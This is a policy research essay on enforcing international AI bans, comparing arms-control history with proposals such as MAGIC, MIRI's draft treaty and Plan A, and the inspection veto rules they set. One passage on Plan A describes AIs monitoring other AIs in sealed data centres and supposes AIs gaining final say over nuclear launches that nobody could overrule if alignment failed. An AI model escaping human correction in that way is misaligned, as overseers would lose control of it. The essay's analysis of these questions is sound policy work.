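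The talks with Russia broke down in 1996. As of 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to foreigners. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Russia faced few consequences for any of this, partly because the British and American governments had other issues with Russia that they cared about more and were more likely to resolve.

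The Soviet case only partly fits the definition of an enforcer exemption. A depositary's duties are largely clerical, and there were no inspectors whose plans the Soviet Union could learn. But its standing as a superpower let it help remove inspections from the treaty. The United States accepted the same text and complied with it, so the wording gave little indication of who intended to cheat.

### American spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

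A powerful state can also abuse a ban by misusing the inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on governments for experts and equipment, and the United States was a major supplier of both.

UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi arms and research sites. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives, and that the relays contained hidden antennas for intercepting the Iraqi army's microwave communications. Most of what the antennas picked up was ordinary military traffic,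 which was valuable to American war planners but had little to do with banned weapons. Gellman's sources said that Washington kept the eavesdropping from both of the diplomats who led UNSCOM, but that the CIA told their American deputy so that headquarters staff wouldn't interfere.

Gellman's account relies on unnamed officials and on documents about a classified operation. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, didn't believe it. He pointed out that Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have found any extra antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story.

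A parallel operation is less in doubt. Scanners picked up the radio messages of Iraqi units that were hiding evidence from the inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it, and the US government confirmed it in January 1999. The scanners helped the inspectors, but press reports summarized by the Arms Control Association claimed that the information also helped the United States target the Iraqi regime when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

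American officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspections but went ahead because discovery seemed unlikely and the stakes in Iraq were high. One said the United States wanted its own access to Iraqi communications and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked.

Iraq had already shut the inspectors out after the December bombing, so the revelations didn't end the inspections. But they did support Iraq's long-standing complaint that UNSCOM was full of spies, at a time when Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel soon recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, in place of experts on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its own staff. UNSCOM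 had still done much of its job, as the same panel found that the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes was gone.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first director-general was the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. In May 2000 the member states, including the United States, unanimously gave him a second term, due to run until 2005. Less than two years later, the United States set out to remove him.

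The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes how the OPCW dismissed Bustani. In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call on him to resign. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, leaving the motion well short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then requested a special session of the full membership, where the threshold was two-thirds of the votes cast. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained, so the votes of just under half the states present were enough. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) lists Russia and China among the seven opponents.

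Washington's stated reasons were financial mismanagement, impulsive decisions and work outside the OPCW's remit. These complaints had some basis. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* gives the American case but also cites several OPCW officials and delegates who thought Bustani secretive and abrasive. Britain also voted against him, and a minister told parliament that Bustani had lost the confidence of many council members.

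Bustani believes the real reason was Iraq, which he had been urging to join the convention and so open itself to OPCW inspectors. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, he argues that the inspectors would have found no chemical weapons, which would have destroyed the American case for an invasion. John Bolton, the US official who led the campaign, disputes this. The United States argued in 2002 that the Security Council already had its own inspectors for Iraq and that a second set would undermine them. No stockpiles were found after the 2003 invasion, so Bustani was right about the weapons, but this doesn't prove his claim about the motive. Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the special session, later said that many delegates suspected the Americans of wanting no outside interference over Iraq and that this "could be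 the case".

In July 2003 the tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international organizations, ruled for Bustani and awarded him damages. It called his dismissal an "unacceptable violation" of the principles that protect international civil servants, the Sun Journal reports. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and the war in Iraq had begun. The United States had secured his removal through a vote, and the tribunal could only compensate him.

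The governments that voted with Washington may have thought Bustani was a bad manager. But every later director-general knows that a major funder can get the head of the inspectorate dismissed in about three months. This could affect which inspections a director is willing to fight for, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

### The American right to refuse a chemical inspection

The United States has also written an exemption for itself into domestic law. In October 1998, eighteen months after the country ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an act to implement it. Section 307 lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if he decides the inspection may threaten national security. The convention allows a government to cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, but not to refuse a challenge inspection altogether.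 The Senate had already made it a condition of ratification that no samples from American sites would go to laboratories abroad.

A critic quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy said that American legislation "conflicts with the terms of the inspection provisions". This is hard to dispute on the wording, but the practical effect is less clear. American plants have received routine OPCW inspections for decades. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had occasion to refuse one. Perhaps governments saw no point in asking, or never had strong enough suspicions to accuse another member in public.

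Because the exemption is in a national statute, someone who read only the treaty would think the United States had accepted the same inspections as everyone else. If A joined an AI ban and its legislature then passed a similar law, A could refuse an inspection of its classified site without any change to the ban.

### Bans that the great powers kept

The best evidence that leading states do uphold bans is that Russia and the United States destroyed their chemical weapons stockpiles under inspection. Russia, which had declared the most at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in September 2017. Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline by a decade or more, mainly because destroying nerve gas safely is slow and expensive. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that the Biological Weapons Convention will probably need similar declarations, visits and inspections to be effective.

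Inspectors could confirm only the destruction of what the two countries had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. A small undeclared stock or a working laboratory could evidently survive a huge and genuine disarmament programme.

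Missile inspections also worked. A treaty that Gorbachev and President Reagan signed in December 1987 required the Soviet Union and the United States to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had eliminated 2,692 by June 1991. Inspectors from each side watched missiles being cut up, visited bases at short notice and lived for years outside a missile factory on the other's territory. The right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile after inspections ended. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

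Gorbachev's government honoured the missile treaty and accepted American inspectors at a missile factory while it continued the Soviet biological programme and lied about Biopreparat. Neither cheating nor compliance therefore describes Soviet conduct in both cases. Inspection is an obvious difference between them, but it can't explain everything, because both countries wanted to be rid of the missiles, which are also much easier to count than microbes.

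The lack of inspections didn't make everyone cheat, either. When Soviet and Russian teams toured former American germ-weapon sites in the 1990s, they saw derelict equipment, some of it from the 1940s. But press reports in September 2001 revealed that the CIA had since built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax. Government lawyers considered this defensive research and therefore legal, but some arms-control experts disagreed. A "defensive research" clause in an AI ban would invite the same sort of argument.

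### How far the record applies to AI

These cases don't show how often great powers cheat. Biopreparat became known because Pasechnik defected, and the antennas in Iraq became known because officials talked to a reporter. If another government broke a ban and nobody talked, its treaty would look like a success. Compliance also gets little attention, so the true record isn't necessarily much worse than the known one. The cases do show that a great power can break a ban it helped write, employ tens of thousands of people to do so, and keep the proof from other governments for 17 years.

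A secret AI project would be easier to detect than past weapons programmes in some ways and harder in others. The purpose of a data centre is as hard to judge from outside as that of a vaccine plant. But Soviet biologists could grow their germs domestically, whereas a large AI project needs enough chips and power to give other governments more to look for. An AI project might also need far fewer people than Biopreparat, and so produce fewer defectors. A model is easier to hide than a missile, because anyone with access can copy it onto a few disks.

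The Iraq and Bustani cases apply more directly to an AI ban, since they depended on the institution and hardly on the weapon. An AI ban authority would probably need monitoring equipment in foreign data centres, and the countries best able to build and maintain it are the ones with the most advanced AI. Their technicians could learn much more there than an army's routine movements, including a competitor's training methods. The authority's large contributors might also lose patience with its director and its budget.

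Speed is probably the most worrying difference. Britain and the United States investigated the Soviet programme for more than six years, from Pasechnik's defection to the collapse of the talks, and never got into the military laboratories. The training run at A's classified site takes a few weeks. An inquiry ten times as fast as the one into Biopreparat would still reach the site months after the model was finished.

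## Which proposed AI bans would let the enforcer build advanced AI?

Some proposals would let the enforcer build the AI they forbid to others. The clearest example is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a 2023 plan for an international laboratory with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is much stricter and names no exempt country, but the United States and China could loosen it for themselves without anyone else's consent. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario better known as Plan A, would let existing companies continue training AI under joint American and Chinese supervision.

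### The nuclear plans of 1946

The idea of giving the enforcer a monopoly goes back to the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In March 1946 the US State Department released a report that a group of consultants had written for a committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal chaired the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the central ideas. The consultants thought a ban policed only by inspectors would fail. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners planned to do next.

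The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run all enrichment plants and the reactors that could make plutonium for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Any enrichment plant the authority didn't run would break the rules, so an inspector who found one wouldn't need to know what it was for.

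A government might seize the authority's plants. The consultants wanted to spread the plants around the world so that no country could get a decisive lead by taking the ones on its own soil.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no great power could veto. He also proposed that only the authority enforcing the ban be allowed to research atomic explosives, arguing that it couldn't recognize a secret bomb project unless it knew more about bombs than anyone else.

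The United States would have kept its own bombs, of which it had about nine, until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy its bombs first, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and to settle the details of inspection separately. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Its weapons project was already well under way in 1946, so Stalin might have refused any plan that opened his country to inspectors, but the American timetable gave him a reason he could defend publicly.

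An AI ban could run into the same problem. If states A and B both had frontier models when they signed, each could insist on keeping its own until inspections had been shown to work. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and the state with the better models would have a strong incentive to say it hadn't yet.

### One laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a similar monopoly for AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.) Only their consortium would be allowed to train a model above a fixed amount of compute, for which they suggested 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in MIRI's later draft. Member governments would order cloud providers to block larger runs and check that other members were doing the same. Members would also cut off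 chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would slowly build stronger models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be specialized tools for problems such as cancer. General-purpose systems able to do much of the world's paid work might come later, and the members would share the gains.

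This arrangement has advantages. A laboratory with no competitors can take as long as it likes to check a model, whereas companies in a race fall behind when they pause to do so. *Taking control* (2023), which combines the same consortium with a worldwide cap on compute, makes this argument and adds that the world would gain democratic oversight of the technology. Small countries would also get a share of the benefits, which a race between American and Chinese companies doesn't promise them.

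But most members would see little of the work they were paying for. Hausenloy and colleagues want the site to be among the most secure on Earth and cut off from the internet. Staff would work in separate teams and could go to prison for leaks. The laboratory would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many states might take part in the ban but few in the most advanced work. Those few would have the world's best AI, and the other governments would have to take their word for what it could do. The proposal leaves open how members would vote, who would appoint the director and who could raise the compute cap.

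Secrecy might not hold anyway. The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested one.

Scattering enrichment plants, the nuclear consultants' protection against seizure, wouldn't work well for AI either. It works for enrichment because each plant holds only part of the supply, but a trained model is a file, so a state that seized one laboratory could copy the whole model. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which is easier to guard but puts everything in one place.

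*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, kept a joint international laboratory and proposed a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence. Permission to do advanced research would then at least not include permission to build the most dangerous systems.

Another argument for a monopoly is that it would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty that lets every country develop AI within limits. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue this in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, though they note that a monopoly might weaken national sovereignty. They also find no clear case of great powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which counts against an equal ban. They don't choose between the options and think it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

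The claim about monitoring is right for uranium enrichment, where finding an unauthorized plant is enough to establish a violation. It is less convincing for MAGIC, which would let companies everywhere keep their data centres for running models and training small ones. An inspector who found 10,000 chips would still have to work out what they were being used for. Much less monitoring would be needed only if the authority owned the big data centres too, as its nuclear predecessor would have owned the plants. The authority would then control most of the world's computing power for AI as well as the best models.

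### A ban on everyone, with openings

MIRI's treaty team considered a joint international project to build superintelligence and rejected it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably share human aims (the alignment problem), so an international laboratory could lose control of one just as a company could. They would therefore ban everyone from building one until researchers have solved this problem, which might take decades.

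The proposal's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what it took to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, which leaves a margin in case methods improve. Reaching the monitoring threshold of 10²² would take 16 H100s about a week, so a hobbyist wouldn't cross it by accident. Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that were over the limit by mid-2025. The definitions apply the 10²³ cap on further training to each run, so several approved runs on one model could together exceed it unless the inspectors objected.

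The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so Article II adds a presumption that any development over the limits is an attempt at superintelligence unless the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, has explicitly authorized it.

The technical body's power to authorize such work is probably the broadest exception in the text. Under Article IV.4, it may allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director-general considers safe. The article sets no upper limit for these runs. The United States and China together appoint the director-general, and either can veto an approval.

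Most of these exemptions are sensible, since banning a model that reads X-rays would lead to deaths and protect nobody. The exemption for "safety evaluations" is harder to limit, because finding out whether a large model is dangerous may require training one. If governments A and B were the two in charge and the director-general agreed, each could have a large model for safety research, and no other country could stop them.

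The director-general may also change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change can last 30 days without the two governments' approval, though either could presumably veto it sooner. The wording allows looser limits as well as tighter ones, though the provision seems intended for tightening them. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the normal limit.

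The developer of any run above the monitoring line must give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the finished model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's internal numbers, and anyone with one and suitable chips can run the model. The technical body needs this access to see whether AI is improving despite the research ban, but it could also collect copies of the strongest new models that anyone may lawfully train.

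Article XIII gives no party access to another's model without the owner's permission, but Article X requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives to the United States and China. A lawyer would probably say the specific rule about models overrides the general one about information, but negotiators would be wise to state this explicitly.

At first the collection wouldn't be much of a monopoly, since its models would be weaker than the best of 2025. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the research ban didn't slow that decline, a model trained at the compute limit after three years could match one that would have needed 27 times that compute at the start.

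The prohibitions also apply only to states. Each party promises to stay within the limits and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding them. The technical body is not a party, and international organizations usually have immunity from the courts of their host country. The draft gives this body facilities for testing models. The body has no mandate to train its own models, but no clause forbids it from doing so.

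Finally, the United States and China could rewrite any of these terms. Under Article XIV of MIRI's treaty, an amendment needs only the agreement of their Executive Council. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its non-nuclear parties a vote on amendments. A country that objected to an exemption for the United States and China could leave MIRI's treaty after a year's notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

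Scher and colleagues would leave the decision to two countries because AI changes quickly, and a treaty that many governments must agree to amend would soon be out of date. They add that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure, since neither country can relax them alone. This protects each of the two countries from the other, but it doesn't protect other countries if those two agree.

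Scher and colleagues also suggest lifting the ban once alignment researchers have had years of success and several other conditions hold, possibly including a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. MIRI's ban might therefore eventually lead to something like MAGIC, and the same two governments would decide when.

### Letting companies continue under supervision

Plan A is based on the worry that a long halt would collapse. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants its development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

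*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who wrote parts of the scenario, describes a deal in which the two governments trace existing chips and jointly control the supply of new ones. They move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can monitor the other's activity. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time. Everyone in the world may use the results.

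In the mid-2030s the companies pause once their systems are about as able as the most gifted humans. These systems then work on alignment inside sealed data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Even on this slower schedule, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduce a podcast about the plan, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

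Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not going slower. Arms-control agreements tend to fall apart, and a treaty that spent 50 years doing nothing would probably leave the world where it started. A covert project using the few chips that inspectors missed would in time catch up, although *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" in its estimates of such projects. Better chips and methods would eventually let a university laboratory carry out dangerous training. A long delay would also prolong other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

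Plan A gives neither government a formal right to exceed the ceiling. It also lets the public use the same models as the enforcers, a protection against monopoly that the other designs lack. Companies would have to publish their research, but not their models' weights. An enforcer that cheated would therefore compete with strong public systems, whereas under a complete halt it would be far ahead of everyone.

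Still, a government that held the model itself could remove its safeguards and run as many copies as its chips allowed, which it couldn't do through a company's website. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would stay private, since a government that believed in superintelligence would want to take them over. This objection seems fair, because the plan depends on the US government being alarmed enough to share control of its chips with China, yet willing to leave the models with private firms.

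Other countries would have little influence. They would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers on the rules, and would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in exchange for following them. The blog calls their inclusion "a nice gesture", on the grounds that no other country could do much with AI alone.

Around 2040, once everyone was very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders would keep making everyday policy. An American president or a Chinese leader could no longer exploit the enforcer's position to start a war, because an AI would refuse. But if the alignment work had failed, nobody could overrule the AIs.

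### Building AI to find out what a cheat could build

Under a complete halt, no lawful laboratory would work at the frontier, so inspectors couldn't know what a covert project with a given number of chips might achieve. They could overlook a dangerous project or persuade a government to bomb a harmless site. Plan A largely avoids this problem.

Some people who raised this problem with MIRI's team suggest a shadow project as a remedy. The authority would estimate how many chips a covert project could have, give that many to a closely supervised team of its own, and see how far the team got. This would be a custodial exemption, though better justified than most. Baruch made much the same case for letting his authority study atomic explosives.

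A member of MIRI's team is undecided about letting the enforcing authority build advanced AI. The researcher sometimes worries that the authority might follow an imaginary rival into disaster by building what it was set up to prevent, but at other times compares the idea to the mock attacks that security specialists make on their own systems. The researcher also points out that if an international body could safely oversee the development of superintelligence, the world probably wouldn't need MIRI's ban. But a ban that lasted decades would make the authority more ignorant every year, so the researcher would leave the choice to the treaty's negotiators.

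The size of a shadow project would depend on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing power escapes monitoring. The same researcher guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A shadow project at the upper end would be a major AI laboratory, with the most advanced models that anyone could lawfully own. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would supply much of the evidence for the estimate, and either government could exaggerate the threat to get a bigger project.

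The authority could instead train a series of small models and extrapolate from them, which would leave it with little worth stealing. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so small experiments might miss the danger that the shadow project was supposed to find.

The table sets out what each AI proposal would allow, with the American bill from Sanders and Casar for comparison.

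| Proposal | Who may build what | Who supervises | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Only the consortium may train above the cap; others may train below it | Member states check one another; oversight of the laboratory itself is unsettled | Unsettled |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Anyone in a member state may train up to 10²² FLOP, and up to 10²⁴ with approval; larger runs need a carve-out | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The United States and China together; the director-general alone for 30 days in urgent cases |
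| Plan A (2026) | Existing companies, up to a rising ceiling on capability | American and Chinese auditors | The United States and China together |
| Shadow project | The authority's own team, with as many chips as a covert project might have | Unsettled | Unsettled, left to negotiators |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Nobody may build superintelligence, though the position of federal agencies is unclear; work at or above 10²⁵ FLOP pauses until there are rules | A new federal department | The department for its own rules; Congress for the ban |

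## Who could block an inspection of a powerful member?

Under MIRI's November 2025 agreement, either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself with a single vote. Under MIRI's earlier draft treaty, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, a 15-member council approves inspections by majority vote, so a suspected country would need help from several other governments to block one. Existing arms-control bodies differ just as widely. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a sanctions resolution, while blocking a chemical weapons inspection takes 31 of 41 votes.

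A state that loses the vote on an inspection can still object to the choice of inspectors or refuse to let them in, and it may escape punishment for doing so if it has influential allies.

### Two drafts from the same institute

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its executive council would consist of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. Each of the 15 would have one vote. Any party to the treaty could request a challenge inspection, which would need approval by "a majority of the Executive Council". If that means a majority of all members, approval would take eight votes. The voting rules don't stop a suspected member from voting on its own case, but to block the inspection it would need seven other members to vote no or abstain.

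Members could block an inspection more easily by staying away. The council needs a quorum of two-thirds of its 15 members, so six absences would prevent a vote. The five permanent members would need only one more government to join them. The drafters modelled these procedures on the IAEA's and presumably didn't intend this result. They could prevent it by dropping the quorum for inspection votes.

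The November agreement, by Scher and colleagues, requires its initial two-member council to reach consensus before a challenge inspection, even if one of the members is the suspect.

Scher and colleagues think the voting rules should reflect the fact that no AI agreement is viable without both the United States and China. They also argue that a small council is quick, and that this design lets each country give up as little autonomy as possible and keep its intelligence services free to investigate the other. The annotations to the book's treaty had already described a two-country arrangement as an alternative, and warned that governments may not trust an international organization to stay independent of its most powerful members. The treaty still used the larger council because it was meant to illustrate a world in which many governments had recognized the danger.

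If A and B were the two council members, the veto would matter less for sites that A declared. A's 10,000 chips are far above the threshold for declaring a cluster, and monitoring declared clusters doesn't require a new council vote for each visit. Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites, and blocking one could stop anyone from proving that the site was illegal.

Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors. The authority would keep lists of approved people, which should prevent most last-minute arguments. But a state could still approve only inspectors it expected to be lenient, or keep its list so short that nobody on it was available.

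### What else a veto would cover

Inspections are only one of the decisions that A could block under the November agreement. Its council needs consensus for everything it actively decides, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body. Four other powers follow from this:

- A could block a formal finding that it had violated the agreement.
- If the technical body ordered a pause in one of A's training runs because the model looked dangerous, A could veto the order.
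- A could refuse to adopt the authority's budget, which the council members themselves pay for.
- If A attacked a data centre in another country, the council couldn't rule the attack disproportionate without A's agreement.

In the book's treaty, a majority of the council decides whether a party has broken the rules. All the parties fund the budget and vote on it in a general conference. Removing the director-general takes ten of the council's 15 votes, so six members could protect a director whom a great power wanted to remove. José Bustani, the director of the chemical weapons inspectorate, had no such protection once the United States took his case to the full membership, where abstentions didn't count.

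Requiring consensus makes the November agreement stricter than the book's treaty on declared training runs. Inspectors from both countries must approve any declared run above the monitoring threshold, so B can stop such a run in A's territory. Under the book's treaty, 30 days without a response from the agency would count as approval, though the agency could extend the deadline. But requiring consensus also makes the November agreement weaker on training that A hides, because a secret run can't be inspected unless A and B agree.

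### Verification and force without a vote

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the intelligence services of the United States and China, rather than on the council, to detect violations by either country. Those services would also receive everything the technical body learned. Every party would promise not to interfere with the others' remote sensing or hide its activities from it. Parties would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter a great deal, since it took a defector to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

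If B found credible evidence that A was breaking the agreement, Article XII would let B take "Protective Actions" without asking the council first. These could include launching cyberattacks on an AI project, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. B would have to act proportionately, explain itself publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Except in emergencies, it would have to try gentler measures first, such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the Security Council. The council would review B's action afterwards, but B could block any finding against itself.

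This limits A's veto, because A can keep inspectors out of its site but can't use a vote to protect the site from sabotage. A would also have promised in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack. But a nuclear-armed government seems unlikely to keep that promise after a rival bombed one of its military laboratories, and B would know this. B might therefore hesitate to attack even with good evidence.

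Article XII also works badly without inspections. B needs credible evidence before it can lawfully attack, and an inspection is one of the safest ways to get that evidence or to clear A of suspicion. If A blocks the inspection, B may have to choose between doing nothing and using sabotage or force based on intelligence that could be wrong.

A's refusal would be evidence of a violation, but perhaps weak evidence. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the site is training forbidden AI, and that A would certainly refuse an inspection if it were. If A would also refuse to open 80 per cent of its innocent military sites, a refusal raises B's estimate only to about 12 per cent. If A would refuse to open only 10 per cent of them, the same refusal raises it to about 53 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a refusal is much stronger evidence if A usually agrees to inspections.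 A veto that A can use routinely and without penalty therefore makes each refusal less suspicious.

Other countries would be worse off than B. A small country could ask for an inspection of A and could legally take protective action if it had the evidence. But it would have no right to the technical body's full reports and no realistic way to force A to stop, so it would have to hope that B had noticed the problem and cared about it.

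### How existing treaties decide

Under the chemical weapons ban, a requested inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The director-general chooses the inspection team and checks the paperwork, and preparations begin immediately. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council generally works by consensus, according to *Executive Council*, a page on the website of the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, but stopping an inspection takes a three-quarter majority of all 41 members, or 31 votes.

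Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in this decision. If both sit on the council, 39 members remain and 31 of them must vote to stop the inspection, so nine abstentions are enough to let it proceed. To discourage harassment, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the council consider charging the accuser for some of the cost of an abusive request.

Legally, then, no great power can veto a chemical inspection of itself. A government could still refuse to admit the inspectors, as the American statute allows the president to do, but everybody would see that it had broken its word. Under the November agreement, by contrast, A could keep the inspectors out without breaking any rule.

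Under the nuclear test ban, a 51-member executive council must approve each on-site inspection. Article IV of CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), published by the organization preparing to enforce it, requires 30 votes in favor and gives the council 96 hours to decide. Other important decisions normally need two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. To block an inspection, a suspect therefore needs 22 members, possibly including itself, to vote no, abstain or stay away. The council's seats are divided among six regions, and the two largest have ten each, so no two regions could block an inspection by themselves. Great powers have no veto, but they can normally count on a seat because each region fills at least a third of its seats according to criteria such as nuclear capability and contributions to the budget.

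The United States originally wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, as with chemical weapons. By the summer of 1996, the draft required a simple majority, which would have been 26 votes, to approve an inspection. China thought this too low, so the negotiators raised the number to 30 to get its support. The treaty isn't in force, so the voting rule has never been tested in practice.

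The IAEA's board of governors has 35 members and decides most matters by a simple majority of those voting. This makes it fairly easy to accuse a state, but acting on the accusation is much harder. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of suspected plutonium work in North Korea. Scher and colleagues point out that it drew on intelligence from member states. The board supported the demand, but North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board voted 28 to 2 to report the case to the Security Council. China voted against and lost, but it had a veto in the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and didn't impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until after the country's first bomb test in 2006.

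Except on procedural matters, a Security Council decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it decides on sanctions or force. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

| Decision | Members | Votes needed to approve | Fewest members that can block |
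|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection under the November agreement | 2 at first | Both | 1 |
| Inspection under the book's treaty | 15 | 8 | 8 by voting no or abstaining, 6 by staying away |
| Inspection under the chemical weapons ban | 41 | None, since it goes ahead by default | 31, all voting to stop it |
| Inspection under the nuclear test ban | 51 | 30 | 22 |
| Finding of non-compliance by the IAEA board | 35 | More in favour than against | 18 if everyone votes |
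| Sanctions by the Security Council | 15 | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members |

### The reversed veto in the Iran deal

Diplomats have found one way to make a Security Council veto trigger action instead of blocking it. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure, known as snapback, in which the Council would vote on keeping the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

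Under Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old UN sanctions would return automatically. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back without Russian or Chinese consent.

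Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. It needed nine votes in favour and got four, with nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

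Nine governments opposed further relief, the number needed to impose sanctions under the ordinary procedure. But without the reversal, Russia or China could have vetoed a sanctions resolution, and Iran would have kept its relief.

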